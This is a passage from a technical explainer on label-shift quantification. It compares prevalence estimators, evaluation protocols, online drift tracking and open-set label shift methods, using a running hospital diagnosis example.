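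The original version repeated this with 10, 20 and so on up to 110 bins, and took the median of the 11 estimates. Maletzke and colleagues later argued that fewer than 20 bins usually work best. Their framework, DyS, lets the user choose the distance, and they often got the best results with the Topsøe distance.

With more than two classes, one can estimate each class's share by treating all the others as a single class, then rescale the estimates to add up to 100%. But as Moreo and colleagues point out, that combined class is itself a mixture, so the label shift assumption can fail for it, as it can for merged classes in BBSE.

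The alternative is to keep all the classes and make a separate histogram of each class's scores, but this loses track of which scores occur together. For example, one group of three patients might have the scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and another group might have (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Both groups produce the same histograms, even though for the patient most likely to have the first disease, the next most likely disease is the second in one group and the third in the other. A joint histogram would preserve this information, but with 28 classes and eight bins per score it would need about 23.5 million bins.

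### Smooth densities instead of bins

Moreo and colleagues' own method, KDEy, replaces the bins with *kernel density estimation*. It places a small bell curve on the score vector of each labelled case and averages the curves within each class. This gives each class a smooth density, which describes how often the class produces any given combination of scores. KDEy then finds the mixture of these densities that best matches the target data.

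The researchers tried three ways of measuring the match. KDEy-HD uses the Hellinger distance, which it approximates at 10,000 random points. KDEy-CS uses the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which has an exact formula and is quick to compute. KDEy-ML uses maximum likelihood and chooses the prevalences that maximise

sum over target cases of log(sum over classes of prevalence × density of that class at the case's scores)

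Unlike EM, KDEy-ML uses labelled data to measure how often each class produces particular scores, so in principle it can work with uncalibrated scores. But the user has to choose the width of the bell curves. In the researchers' tests, small changes in this width changed the error only slightly, whereas adding or removing a few bins sometimes changed the error of histogram matching abruptly.

### How researchers test the estimators

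A labelled dataset has only one set of prevalences, which is enough to test a classifier but not a prevalence estimator. Quantification researchers use the *artificial-prevalence protocol* to test estimators at many prevalences. They choose a prevalence and draw a sample with that prevalence, called a bag, from a pool of labelled cases. They then estimate the bag's prevalence without using its labels, record the error, and repeat this for many bags. In early versions, the prevalence of the positive class went from 0% to 100% in small steps. With more than two classes, researchers now usually draw the prevalences at random, so that every possible combination is equally likely.

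This protocol favors every method that assumes label shift, because the cases within each class come from the same pool whatever the prevalence. It also gives a lot of weight to shifts that few hospitals will see, since more than 50% of cases are positive in half of the two-class bags. The raw count in the running example has an average absolute bias of 8.3 points over the full range of prevalences. For prevalences between 25% and 40%, the average is only 1.1 points, which is less than the noise that the correction would add with 500 patients.

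With many classes, by contrast, random draws almost never give one class a large share. In 5,000 random draws of 28 prevalences, only about nine would include a class with a share above 30%. The draws would almost never include an outbreak in which one disease accounts for half of all cases.

A large number of bags can also make results look more precise than they are. For 11 collections of tweets, Moreo and colleagues drew 1,000 bags of 100 tweets from pools of 787 to 3,813 tweets, so many bags shared tweets. The classifiers tested on each collection's bags also all had the same training data. A significant difference between two methods over these bags may therefore not hold for another set of tweets.

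Most comparisons score only point estimates. Vucetic and Obradovic, in *Classification on Data with Biased Class Distribution*, tested intervals. They wanted to know how common disordered proteins are, since protein databases contain mostly ordered ones. They built the intervals with a bootstrap, discarding any resample that gave an impossible prevalence. In simulations with 16 combinations of sample size and number of classes, their 90% intervals contained the true values 83% to 92% of the time.

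### One percentage point can be a small error or a large one

*Evaluation Measures for Quantification* argues that the field has put much more effort into new methods than into how to measure their accuracy. The two usual measures can rank the same methods differently.

*Absolute error* is the difference between the true and estimated prevalence, averaged over the classes. If 1% of patients are ill and the estimate is 2%, the absolute error is one percentage point. It is also one point if 50% are ill and the estimate is 51%.

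*Relative error* divides each class's error by its true prevalence before averaging. In the first case, the error is 1 for illness and 0.01 for health, or 0.51 on average. In the second case, the average is 0.02, about 25 times smaller. A hospital planning beds cares about the absolute error, while someone tracking a rare infection needs to know whether it has doubled.

When a class is absent, relative error depends on the bag size. To avoid dividing by zero, researchers add a small number to the true prevalence, usually 1 divided by twice the bag size. If nobody is ill and the estimate is 1%, the relative error is about 1 in a bag of 100 patients and about 10 in a bag of 1,000, so scores from bags of different sizes are not comparable. Relative error also penalizes overestimates of a rare class so heavily that a method tuned to minimize it will tend to give low estimates when the data are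 ambiguous.

### The LeQua competition

LeQua 2022 was a public quantification competition that used Amazon product reviews. *Quantification using Permutation-Invariant Networks based on Histograms* (2024) describes its four tasks. Two provided the raw text, and two provided each review as a list of 300 numbers. For each format, one task had two classes, positive and negative reviews, and the other had 28 kinds of product. In the numerical task with 28 classes, teams received 20,000 labelled reviews and 1,000 practice bags with known prevalences. The organisers tested the methods on 5,000 more bags of 1,000 reviews each, with relative error as the official measure. According to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the organisers also gave every team free software with the standard methods so that newcomers could start from a strong baseline.

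*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) reports that EM and DyS did very well. Moreo and colleagues later tested a wider range of methods on the two numerical tasks, tuning them separately for each measure. The absolute errors below are in percentage points.

| Method | 2 classes: absolute | 2 classes: relative | 28 classes: absolute | 28 classes: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
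| BBSE-soft | 2.64 | 0.165 | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| Histograms, Hellinger distance | 2.37 | 0.117 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| EM, not recalibrated | 2.36 | 0.109 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| KDEy-HD | 2.35 | 0.118 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| KDEy-ML | 2.42 | 0.116 | 1.15 | 0.83 |

With two classes, the last four methods were within 0.1 points of each other in absolute error, and EM had the lowest relative error. With 28 classes, KDEy-HD was clearly best on both measures. It also beat the competition's best scores, which were 1.17 points of absolute error and a relative error of about 0.88. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.087987, which must be a misprint because the KDEy scores reported as beating it are around 0.8.) The competitors did not have the answers to the test bags, but these were public by the time Moreo and colleagues tested KDEy.

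The lower absolute errors with 28 classes do not mean the task was easier. If all combinations of prevalences were equally likely, guessing equal shares without looking at the reviews would give an error of about 25 points with two classes and 2.6 points with 28. The best methods removed more than 90% of that error with two classes but only about 60% with 28.

### Twenty-four methods on forty datasets

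Schumacher and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons, testing 24 methods, none of them their own, in more than five million runs. They used 40 datasets on subjects from spam to wine, and varied the prevalences in both the training and the test data. For 17 of the datasets they also ran a version with three to five classes. Most methods used the same simple classifier, a logistic regression with default settings.

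The table shows the mean absolute error, summed over the classes instead of averaged. With two classes, an error of 0.10 means the estimated prevalence was off by five percentage points.

| Method | 2 classes | 3 to 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| BBSE, hard outputs | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| BBSE-soft | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Median Sweep | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| DyS | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| EM | 0.12–0.13 | 0.28 |

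With two classes, Median Sweep, DyS and Max had the best average ranks. The choice of cut-off explains much of this result. Rogan and Gladen's formula had an error of 0.28 at the default cut-off, while Max had an error of 0.12 with the same classifier. But Median Sweep failed badly on a dataset of nursery-school applications, where the scores were so extreme that rounding them may have left too few usable cut-offs.

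With more than two classes, the ranking of the estimators changed. Median Sweep and DyS were mediocre because they had to treat each class against all the others. EM, BBSE-soft and a method that compares distances between the cases themselves had the lowest errors, which were similar. When the researchers tuned the classifiers on nine of the datasets, EM clearly beat the rest, but they warn against generalising from so few datasets.

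HDy did no better than BBSE with hard outputs in this comparison, but that is not evidence against histogram matching, because Schumacher and colleagues describe their HDy as working with predicted labels. On nearly every dataset, its error was within a few thousandths of hard BBSE's. DyS, the method in their study that compares histograms of scores, was among the best for two classes.

### Where the results conflict

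EM is near the top in most of these comparisons, but its errors vary widely. In the two-class comparison by Schumacher and colleagues, its estimates for a dataset of diamonds were off by 11 points on average, compared with less than one point for Median Sweep. On a dataset of Turkish student evaluations, EM was the best of all 24 methods, off by 8 points compared with 13 for Median Sweep. Poor calibration probably caused EM's large error on diamonds, since BBSE-soft, which does not need calibrated scores, was off by only two points using the same kind of scores from the same kind of classifier.

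Recalibration helped the image classifiers of Alexandari and colleagues, but Moreo and colleagues found that recalibrating with BCTS raised EM's average error from 5.1 to 7.3 points on 29 small two-class datasets. On the two-class LeQua task, it made almost no difference. They suggest that logistic regression is already fairly well calibrated, so recalibration had little to correct. Small datasets also leave few labelled cases for fitting the correction. The researchers had chosen each classifier's settings by how well EM performed on practice bags, which already rules out settings that give very bad scores. A hospital with a neural network and thousands of labelled scans is closer to the situation that Alexandari and colleagues studied.

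Researchers also disagree about how well classify and count works. Moreo and Sebastiani reported in 2020 that it came close to the best methods when they tuned the classifier carefully for counting. Schumacher and colleagues found that it still did much worse than the best methods after tuning, although they tuned for ordinary classification. Forman's theorem gives a reason to favor the second finding when shifts are large, because tuning can reduce the method's bias but cannot remove it at every prevalence.

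Most of the evidence that KDEy works better than EM comes from tests by KDEy's inventors. KDEy-ML had a lower absolute error than EM on 14 of their 17 datasets with three or more classes. On the tweets, its average error was only slightly lower, at 6.1 points compared with 6.6 for EM.

A hospital can find out which method works for its own classifier by running the protocol on its source data, with prevalences it considers plausible. The first hospital has 100 ill and 900 healthy patients with known diagnoses. If it used half of them to measure error rates or fit densities, the other half could supply test bags of 200 patients with a prevalence of up to 25%. Because the bags would share many of the same 50 ill patients, a small difference between two methods would mean little. But the test would reveal a large difference, such as EM's failure on the diamonds, before anyone relied on the estimates.

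## How can a drifting prevalence be followed over time?

The estimators described so far treat the target data as one batch with one prevalence. But the prevalence of a disease such as influenza can change while a hospital is still collecting a batch of patient data.

The simplest remedy is a *trailing window*, which applies Rogan and Gladen's formula every day to the positive rate of the last few days. A longer window averages out more noise but includes patients from further back, when the prevalence was different. Suppose the second hospital sees 100 patients a day and knows its error rates exactly. Prevalence has been rising by one percentage point a day and has now reached 20%. An estimate from the last w days has a standard error of about 6.1/√w points and lags behind the true prevalence by (w − 1)/2 points.

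| Window | Noise | Lag | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.1 points | 0 | 6.1 points |
| 3 days | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 days | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 days | 1.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 14 days | 1.6 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Five days is best here, but the best window depends on how fast prevalence is changing, which the hospital does not know. If prevalence rose by only 0.1 points a day, the best window would be about 20 days, with a typical error of 1.7 points. With the original rise but 1,000 patients a day, the best window would be two days.

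A hospital could also fit a straight line through 14 daily estimates and use the line's value for today. This removes the lag and gives a typical error of 3.1 points, but only while the rise continues at the same pace. When the rise stops, the line overshoots for several days.

### Testing every day

A hospital that only wants an alarm could repeat a test such as BBSD every day, but a 5% significance level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the hospital chooses the sample size in advance and tests once. If it tests each day's patients separately at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. If it instead tests all the patients collected so far, the chance grows more slowly because each day's sample overlaps with the previous one, but it still reaches about 25% after 20 days. Under either approach, a false alarm is eventually certain if the hospital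 never stops testing.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, is designed for continuous monitoring. It keeps a running score of how much better a chosen alternative explains the recent outputs than the source data do. To detect a rise in the positive rate from 17% to 24%, the chart changes its score after every patient:

- For a flagged patient, it adds log(0.24/0.17), or 0.345.
- For any other patient, it adds log(0.76/0.83), or −0.088.
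- If the score falls below zero, it returns to zero.

While the positive rate is 17%, the score tends to fall, so it stays near zero most of the time. At 24%, it rises by about 1.6 per 100 patients. With an alarm threshold of about 6, the chart gives one false alarm a year on average and detects a doubling of prevalence after about 330 patients, or a little over three days.

The chart is most useful for small shifts, because it accumulates weak evidence from many days. If prevalence rises only from 10% to 15%, a chart designed for that shift takes about 10 days to detect it, while separate daily tests with the same false-alarm rate would take roughly four weeks. Even the chart designed for a doubling would need only about 12 days to detect this rise, so the hospital does not have to guess the size of the shift precisely.

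The chart needs an accurate source positive rate. If the 17% comes from 1,000 patients, its standard error is 1.2 percentage points. If the true rate were 18.2%, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every 12 weeks instead of once a year.

An *always-valid test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital checks the result. The test starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 0.24/0.17 = 1.41 for every flagged patient and by 0.76/0.83 = 0.92 for every other patient. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.17 × 1.41 + 0.83 × 0.92 = 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Raising the alarm when the number reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

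If prevalence has already doubled when the test starts, the product reaches 20 after about 200 patients. But if the doubling comes after 30 days without a change, the product has shrunk so much by then that it needs about another month to recover. The hospital can avoid this delay by starting a new test every day, each with a higher threshold. If the test that starts on day k must reach 20 × k × (k + 1), the chance that any of the tests ever raises a false alarm is still at most 5%. A doubling on day 31 would then take about six days to detect. The CUSUM chart is faster, but it is certain to raise false alarms from time to time.

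Recent work applies always-valid tests to narrower questions. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) tests whether the data support one shift that the user specifies in advance, such as a doubling in prevalence that a hospital expects in winter. It reports that the test tolerates moderate errors in the specified shift but is sensitive to miscalibrated scores. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) extends this approach to other corrections and relates its stopping rule to Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* describes a sequential test that remains valid however inaccurate the predicted labels are but needs some newly labelled cases at every step.

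### Adapting without seeing any labels

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) treats continuously adjusting the classifier as an online learning problem. After each prediction, the algorithm updates the classifier before the next case arrives, without being given the true class.

The method turns each output into an estimate of the current prevalence. In the running example, a flagged patient gives (1 − 0.10)/0.70, or 129%, and any other patient gives (0 − 0.10)/0.70, or −14%. Neither is a possible prevalence, but when 24% of patients are flagged, the estimates average 20% across all patients.

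The same method estimates the classifier's error rate. The classifier gets 20% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones wrong, so at prevalence π its error rate is 0.20π + 0.10(1 − π). Inserting the two prevalence estimates gives an estimated error rate of 22.9% from a flagged patient and 8.6% from any other. Averaged over patients, these estimates give 12%, the true error rate at the second hospital. Wu and colleagues can do this for any adjustment of the scores, because they can measure on labelled source data how often the adjusted classifier gets each class wrong. This lets them compare adjustments on the current patients without any new diagnoses.

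They tested three ways of choosing the prevalences used to adjust the scores:

- **Follow the history** averages the estimates from all cases so far.
- **A fixed window** averages only the most recent ones.
- **Online gradient descent** starts from some set of prevalences and, after each case, moves them a small step in the direction that most reduces the estimated error.

For the first and third methods, Wu and colleagues prove an upper limit on *regret*, the difference between the algorithm's average error rate and that of the best single set of prevalences chosen after seeing the whole stream. For gradient descent, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of cases, so it halves when the number of cases quadruples. The limit applies to the average over the whole stream, so the algorithm may still do badly in any particular week.

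The guarantee also compares the algorithm only with a single fixed adjustment, which is a weak benchmark when prevalence changes. If the prevalence of a disease is 10% for half the year and 30% for the other half, any single adjustment will be wrong for at least half the year. The proofs assume that the confusion matrix is exactly right. The proof for gradient descent also requires the error rate to be a *convex* function of the chosen prevalences, meaning that it has no separate valleys where the algorithm could get stuck.

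Wu and colleagues simulated streams of 100,000 CIFAR-10 images. The streams used two mixes of classes. In the first, 55% of the images were dogs and every other class, including cats, made up 5%. The second was the same, but with the percentages for dogs and cats swapped. Each stream either moved steadily from one mix to the other or switched back and forth at regular intervals. The table shows the average error rates in percent.

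| Method | Steady change | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Period 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.63 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| Best fixed adjustment | 10.24 | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| All past cases | 10.36 | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 |
| Last 100 cases | 10.19 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| Last 1,000 cases | 9.52 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| Last 10,000 cases | 9.53 | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 |
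| Gradient descent | 9.75 | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

Windows much shorter than the period worked best. A window as long as the period did worst, probably because it is full of data from the old mix just as the new one begins. Gradient descent was never much worse than the best fixed adjustment, but it was hardly better when the mix switched quickly.

Wu and colleagues also classified 58,437 computer-science papers from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, into 23 subject categories in order of submission. Without adjustment, the error rate was 27.2%. Gradient descent reduced it to 25.5%, about the same as the best fixed adjustment. Using a window of 100 papers raised it to 30.1%, which is unsurprising because 100 papers include only about four from an average category. They recommend gradient descent as the default.

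### Competing with a moving target

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, replaced the fixed rival with one that can use the best model for every round. The gap between this rival and the algorithm is called *dynamic regret*. Nobody can keep it small if prevalences jump around without limit, so the guarantee depends on V, the sum of all changes in the prevalences from one round to the next. Over T rounds, the total dynamic regret grows no faster than

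V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Dividing the limit on regret by T gives a limit on the average regret per round of (V/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average change in prevalence per round. If prevalence changes one eighth as fast, this limit halves. The trailing window's error follows the same rule. When the daily rise fell tenfold, from one point to 0.1 points, the typical error of the best window roughly halved, close to the reduction by a factor of 2.2 (the cube root of 10) expected under the rule. If prevalence keeps changing at the same pace, the average regret need not approach zero, however long the algorithm runs.

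Bai and colleagues also object to the convexity assumption of Wu and colleagues. The assumption rarely holds, because adjusting the scores and then choosing the highest-scoring class makes the error rate change in jumps. Bai and colleagues retrain the model instead. In each round, their method estimates the current class mix with BBSE, weights the labelled source cases to match it, and takes one training step. For a simple model such as logistic regression, the expected loss is convex.

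The best training step size depends on V, the total change in class prevalence over all rounds, which nobody knows in advance. The ATLAS algorithm therefore trains several copies of the model with different step sizes and gives more weight to the copies with lower estimated losses. For 10,000 rounds it needs only nine copies, because each step size is double the previous one.

On simulated data with fast, random changes, ATLAS had an error rate of 4.0%, compared with 6.6% for Follow the History. When the mix changed slowly, Follow the History did better, at 4.7% compared with 5.4%. A second version of ATLAS can use a forecast of the next mix. In a simulation with a regular cycle, a forecast based on earlier cycles reduced the error from 4.3% to 3.4%. This suggests that a hospital with several years of seasonal data should use that data to forecast the mix.

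Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, returned to adjusting the scores but tracked prevalence separately. They first estimated prevalence from each case's scores, which gave noisy values like the 129% and −14% above. They then smoothed these estimates with an existing algorithm that combines averages starting at different times and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted best. In effect, the algorithm averages over a window that lengthens while prevalence is stable and shortens after a change.

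The smoothing problem is convex for any classifier, so the method also works with decision trees and vendors' products. Its dynamic regret has the same upper bound as ATLAS's, and Baby and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. As with BBSE, the guarantee requires an invertible confusion matrix and gets weaker as the matrix's smallest singular value falls.

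The two papers disagree about ATLAS. Both tested CIFAR-10 with fast random changes and ten images per round, and found these error rates:

| Method | Bai and colleagues | Baby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 20.8% | 16% |
| Follow the history | 17.1% | 11% |
| Gradient descent on the adjustment | 17.7% | 16% |
| ATLAS | 15.0% | 13% |
| Adaptive averaging | not tested | 10% |
| True prevalences known | not reported | 5.4% |

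One likely reason is the amount of labelled data. ATLAS retrains its model on labelled cases that the original classifier has not seen, and Baby and colleagues deliberately kept this set small. When they enlarged it, the other methods improved while their own method performed about the same. They also ran 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000, which gave ATLAS less time to learn. Adaptive averaging is therefore the better choice for a hospital with few spare labelled cases.

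All the methods still made far more errors than a classifier that knew the true prevalences. Adaptive averaging also did not always beat the simple average. When the prevalences followed a smooth wave, both had an error rate of 11% on CIFAR-10.

### A prior that moves with the data

Hu and Barria also developed a streaming version of their Bayesian method. After each case, it treats the previous estimate as if it came from a certain number of imaginary cases, adds the new case's adjusted scores, and recalculates the prevalences. It then sets the parameters of its Dirichlet prior in proportion to the new prevalences.

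The number of imaginary cases, controlled by a constant c, acts like the length of a window. With 1,000 imaginary cases, each new case moves the estimate about a thousandth of the way towards that case's scores. A larger c therefore makes the estimate steadier but slower to respond. The method stores only the current estimate, so it suits small devices that cannot keep old data.

The printed update requires the true class of the previous case, which is unknown in an unlabelled stream. It also subtracts 1 from every class's count after each case, which would gradually push even a correct estimate of 20% towards zero. The software behind the experiments presumably uses a different update.

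Hu and Barria trained classifiers on versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, then averaged results over 100 random target mixes. On ImageNet with one type of very unequal target mix, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and estimated prevalences was 0.22 for the streaming method, 0.18 for the batch version, 0.23 for MAPLS and 1.58 for ordinary EM. On CIFAR-100, when class sizes in the training data were less unequal, the streaming method was slightly worse than MAPLS.

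These results show that a single pass through the data can be nearly as accurate as repeated passes, but not that the method can follow a moving prevalence. The target mix appears to have stayed fixed within each run, and all the competing methods were batch methods. The estimates settled after about 1,500 to 2,000 cases on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet. At 100 patients a day, even 1,500 cases would take 15 days.

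*Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. The method combines EM with an adaptive prior and adjusts CLIP's scores as images arrive, without retraining the model. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that most methods still work on batches, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* calls streaming estimation crucial future work.

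### When the confusion matrix goes stale

The guarantees of Wu, Bai, Baby and their colleagues all assume that the confusion matrix never changes, which becomes less plausible the longer a monitor runs. Suppose prevalence at the second hospital stays at 10% while an ageing scanner lowers specificity by one percentage point a week, and the hospital keeps using the original sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90.

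| Week | True specificity | Positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 17.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| 8 | 0.82 | 24.2% | 20.3% | 12.0% | 18.2% |

To the hospital, the epidemic appears steady and the classifier appears to be performing well. A better window or a lower regret bound would not help, because the estimates would only follow the wrong prevalence more closely.

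A sudden change can mislead in the other direction. If a software update raised specificity from 0.90 to 0.93, the positive rate would fall to 14.3% and the estimated prevalence to 6.1%, even though the share of patients who were ill had not changed. The hospital should remeasure the confusion matrix after every update, before it interprets the next estimate.

Tracking gradual changes requires a continuous supply of new diagnoses. Suppose the hospital confirmed 50 healthy patients a week, chosen without regard to their flags, and measured specificity on the 200 from the last four weeks. By week eight, this measurement would lag behind the true specificity by about two points. The prevalence estimate would then be about three points too high instead of ten, and the small labelled sample would add about four points of noise. A shorter window would reduce the lag but increase the noise, as it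 does for the positive rate.

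## What happens when new data contain a class the model never saw?

The usual prevalence estimators assume that every class in the target data also occurs in the source data. A new disease breaks this assumption, but the classifier still labels every patient ill or healthy.

Suppose 10% of the second hospital's patients have a condition that did not exist when the first hospital collected its data. Among the other 90%, the prevalence of the old disease is still 10%, and sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The classifier flags half of the patients with the new condition.

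| | Old disease | Healthy | New condition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 81 | 50 | 203 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 729 | 50 | 797 |
| All | 90 | 810 | 100 | 1,000 |

Rogan and Gladen's formula converts the positive rate of 20.3% to an estimated prevalence of (0.203 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 14.7%, but only 9% of all patients have the old disease. Adjusting the scores to this estimate raises a flagged patient's probability of having the old disease from 47% to 58%, further from the true figure of 35%.

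The error depends on how often the classifier flags patients with the new condition. If it flags 50% of them, each one adds (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 0.57, to the estimated number of ill patients. If it flagged 10%, the same rate as for healthy patients, they would add nothing and the estimate would be right. If it flagged 90%, the estimated share of patients who are ill would be 20.4%.

### Known classes keep their appearance

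*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) formalizes this problem as *open-set label shift*. In this setting, p(x|y) stays the same for every known class, but the shares of the known classes may change, and the target data may contain one additional class. Several new diseases would be grouped into that one class. The task is to estimate the share of every class, including the new one, and to build a classifier that can also label inputs as "new".

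This is narrower than the open-world problem in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), where both the inputs and the set of classes may change.

### Why scans alone cannot show how common the new condition is

Even under this definition, unlabelled data do not determine the new class's share. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short algebraic proof, which the 1,000 patients above can illustrate. If we reclassify a random half of the patients with the old disease and a random half of the healthy ones as having the new condition, 45 patients with the old disease and 405 healthy ones remain. The other 550 now have the new condition, which sometimes looks exactly like the old disease or like good health. Any other fraction would work equally well, because every scan is the same as before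 and the two known classes still look as they did in the source data.

The target data set an upper limit on each known class's share. Suppose 30% of healthy source patients score below 0.01 for illness. If 24.3% of target patients score that low, at most 0.243/0.30, or 81%, can be healthy. If only healthy patients score that low, exactly 81% are healthy. The usual assumption is therefore that some inputs come from a known class but never from the new one.

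Inputs that come only from the new class are less informative because they give only a lower bound on its share. If 6% of the target scans show a shadow that never occurs in patients from the known classes, at least 6% of the patients belong to the new class, and more may belong to it without showing the shadow.

With several known classes, Garg and colleagues distinguish three conditions:

- **Weak positivity.** The new class never produces certain inputs, and those inputs alone are enough to tell the known classes' shares apart. This is necessary if every class occurs in the target data, but it is not sufficient.
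- **Strong positivity.** Each known class has some inputs that no other class produces, whether known or new. This is sufficient.
- **Separability.** The new class never produces an input that a known class could produce, and the known classes' shares can be told apart. This is also sufficient.

A small example shows why weak positivity is not enough. Suppose there are five kinds of scan and two known classes, A and B:

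| Kind of scan | Share of class A | Share of class B | Share of target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 23% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 21% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 21% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 23% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 12% |

If the new class never produces scans of kinds 1 and 2, the target data are 50% A, 30% B and 20% new. If it never produces kinds 3 and 4, the data are 30% A, 50% B and 20% new. Both answers fit the table exactly, so choosing between them requires knowing which kinds of scan the new class cannot produce.

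With only one known class, the problem becomes *learning from positive and unlabelled data*, or PU learning, where "positive" means the class with labels. Liu and colleagues give the example of ecologists who have confirmed sightings of a species, plus unlabelled records from a wider region where the species is only sometimes present.

### Reducing many classes to one

If we solve a separate PU problem for each known class and assign the remainder to the new class, the errors from all the estimates add up in the new class's share. Suppose 20% of source patients with the old disease score above 0.95, and nobody else does. If 1.8% of target patients score that high, the old disease's estimated share is 0.018/0.20, or 9%, which is correct. If a tenth of the new-condition patients also score above 0.95, the share of target patients above that score rises to 2.8% and the estimate to 14%. Even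 with a perfect estimate for healthy patients, the new condition's estimated share then falls from 10% to 5%. With 100 known classes, this kind of error can occur in any of 100 estimates.

The method of Garg and colleagues, PULSE, uses the separate estimates only for the mix among the known classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the source data.
2. For each known class, find a score above which nearly all cases belong to that class. Divide the share of target cases above that score by the share of the class's source cases above it. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.
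3. Resample the source data to match this mix. If the mix is right, the target data consist of cases like these plus the new class, which is a single PU problem.
4. Train a second network to separate the resampled source cases from the new class. Repeatedly estimate the new class's share from the network's scores, then leave the target cases that look most familiar out of the next round of training. The number left out matches the estimated share of known cases.
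5. Multiply the second network's probability that a case is known by the first classifier's scores, adjusted for the new mix. The remaining probability goes to the new class.

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets, including photographs, newsgroup posts, cell data (Tabula Muris), breast tumour images (BreakHis) and skin disease photos (DermNet). They picked some classes at random as the new class and changed the proportions of the others. In the table, "separate" means one PU problem per class, and the discriminator is a network that compares source with target data without first correcting the class proportions. Errors are in percentage points.

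| Dataset | Accuracy: no adjustment | Accuracy: separate | Accuracy: PULSE | Error in new share: discriminator | Error: separate | Error: PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 33.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.6% | 36.3% | 63.4% | 4.6 | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Entity30 | 32.0% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 13.5 | 39.4 | 5.4 |
| Newsgroups | 39.3% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 17.6 | 37.3 | 6.1 |
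| Tabula Muris | 33.8% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 7.1 | 30.7 | 5.8 |
| BreakHis | 70.0% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| DermNet | 41.4% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 8.3 | 31.3 | 4.3 |

PULSE had the highest accuracy throughout. The paper also claims that PULSE gave the best estimates of the new class's share on every dataset, but the discriminator's error was smaller on CIFAR-100. On that dataset, the method of solving separate problems recognised 99% of the new cases but only 23% of the known ones, because it called most cases new.

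In these experiments, the new class made up 22% to 64% of the target data. An error of five percentage points is tolerable at that level, but it would hide a new disease early in an epidemic, when perhaps 1% of patients have it. The experiments were also designed so that the known classes satisfied the label shift assumption. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that PULSE can fail if no range of scores belongs almost entirely to one class.

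### Allowing the classes to overlap

Liu and colleagues object that these conditions are hard to guarantee in practice. Normal distributions, for example, violate them because their tails never reach zero. PULSE can give biased estimates when the conditions fail. It also provides no confidence intervals.

Their alternative restricts the shape of the new class instead. For every class k, including the new one, they assume

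density of class k = density of a reference class × exp(α + β × features)

where α and β are different for each class. The user chooses the features, which for images could come from a pretrained network. Bell curves of equal width fit this formula exactly, however much they overlap. The restriction removes the ambiguity because a new class that had absorbed half of the known patients would generally no longer fit the formula.

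An EM algorithm estimates the class shares and the new class's shape together, and Liu and colleagues derive what they believe are the first valid confidence intervals for this problem. They report better estimates and classification than existing methods in simulations and on one real dataset. But the formula may fail if the new class has two forms that look very different. The proof also assumes that the new class's share is above zero, so it does not cover testing whether a new class exists.

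### Adding a score for unfamiliar cases

Another approach starts from *out-of-distribution detection*, which gives each case a score for how familiar it looks. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, treat this score as the probability that a case belongs to any known class. Suppose a patient has scores of 0.70 for ill and 0.30 for healthy, and a familiarity score of 0.60. Multiplying gives 0.42 for ill and 0.18 for healthy, and the remaining 0.40 goes to "new". Their method then has three stages:

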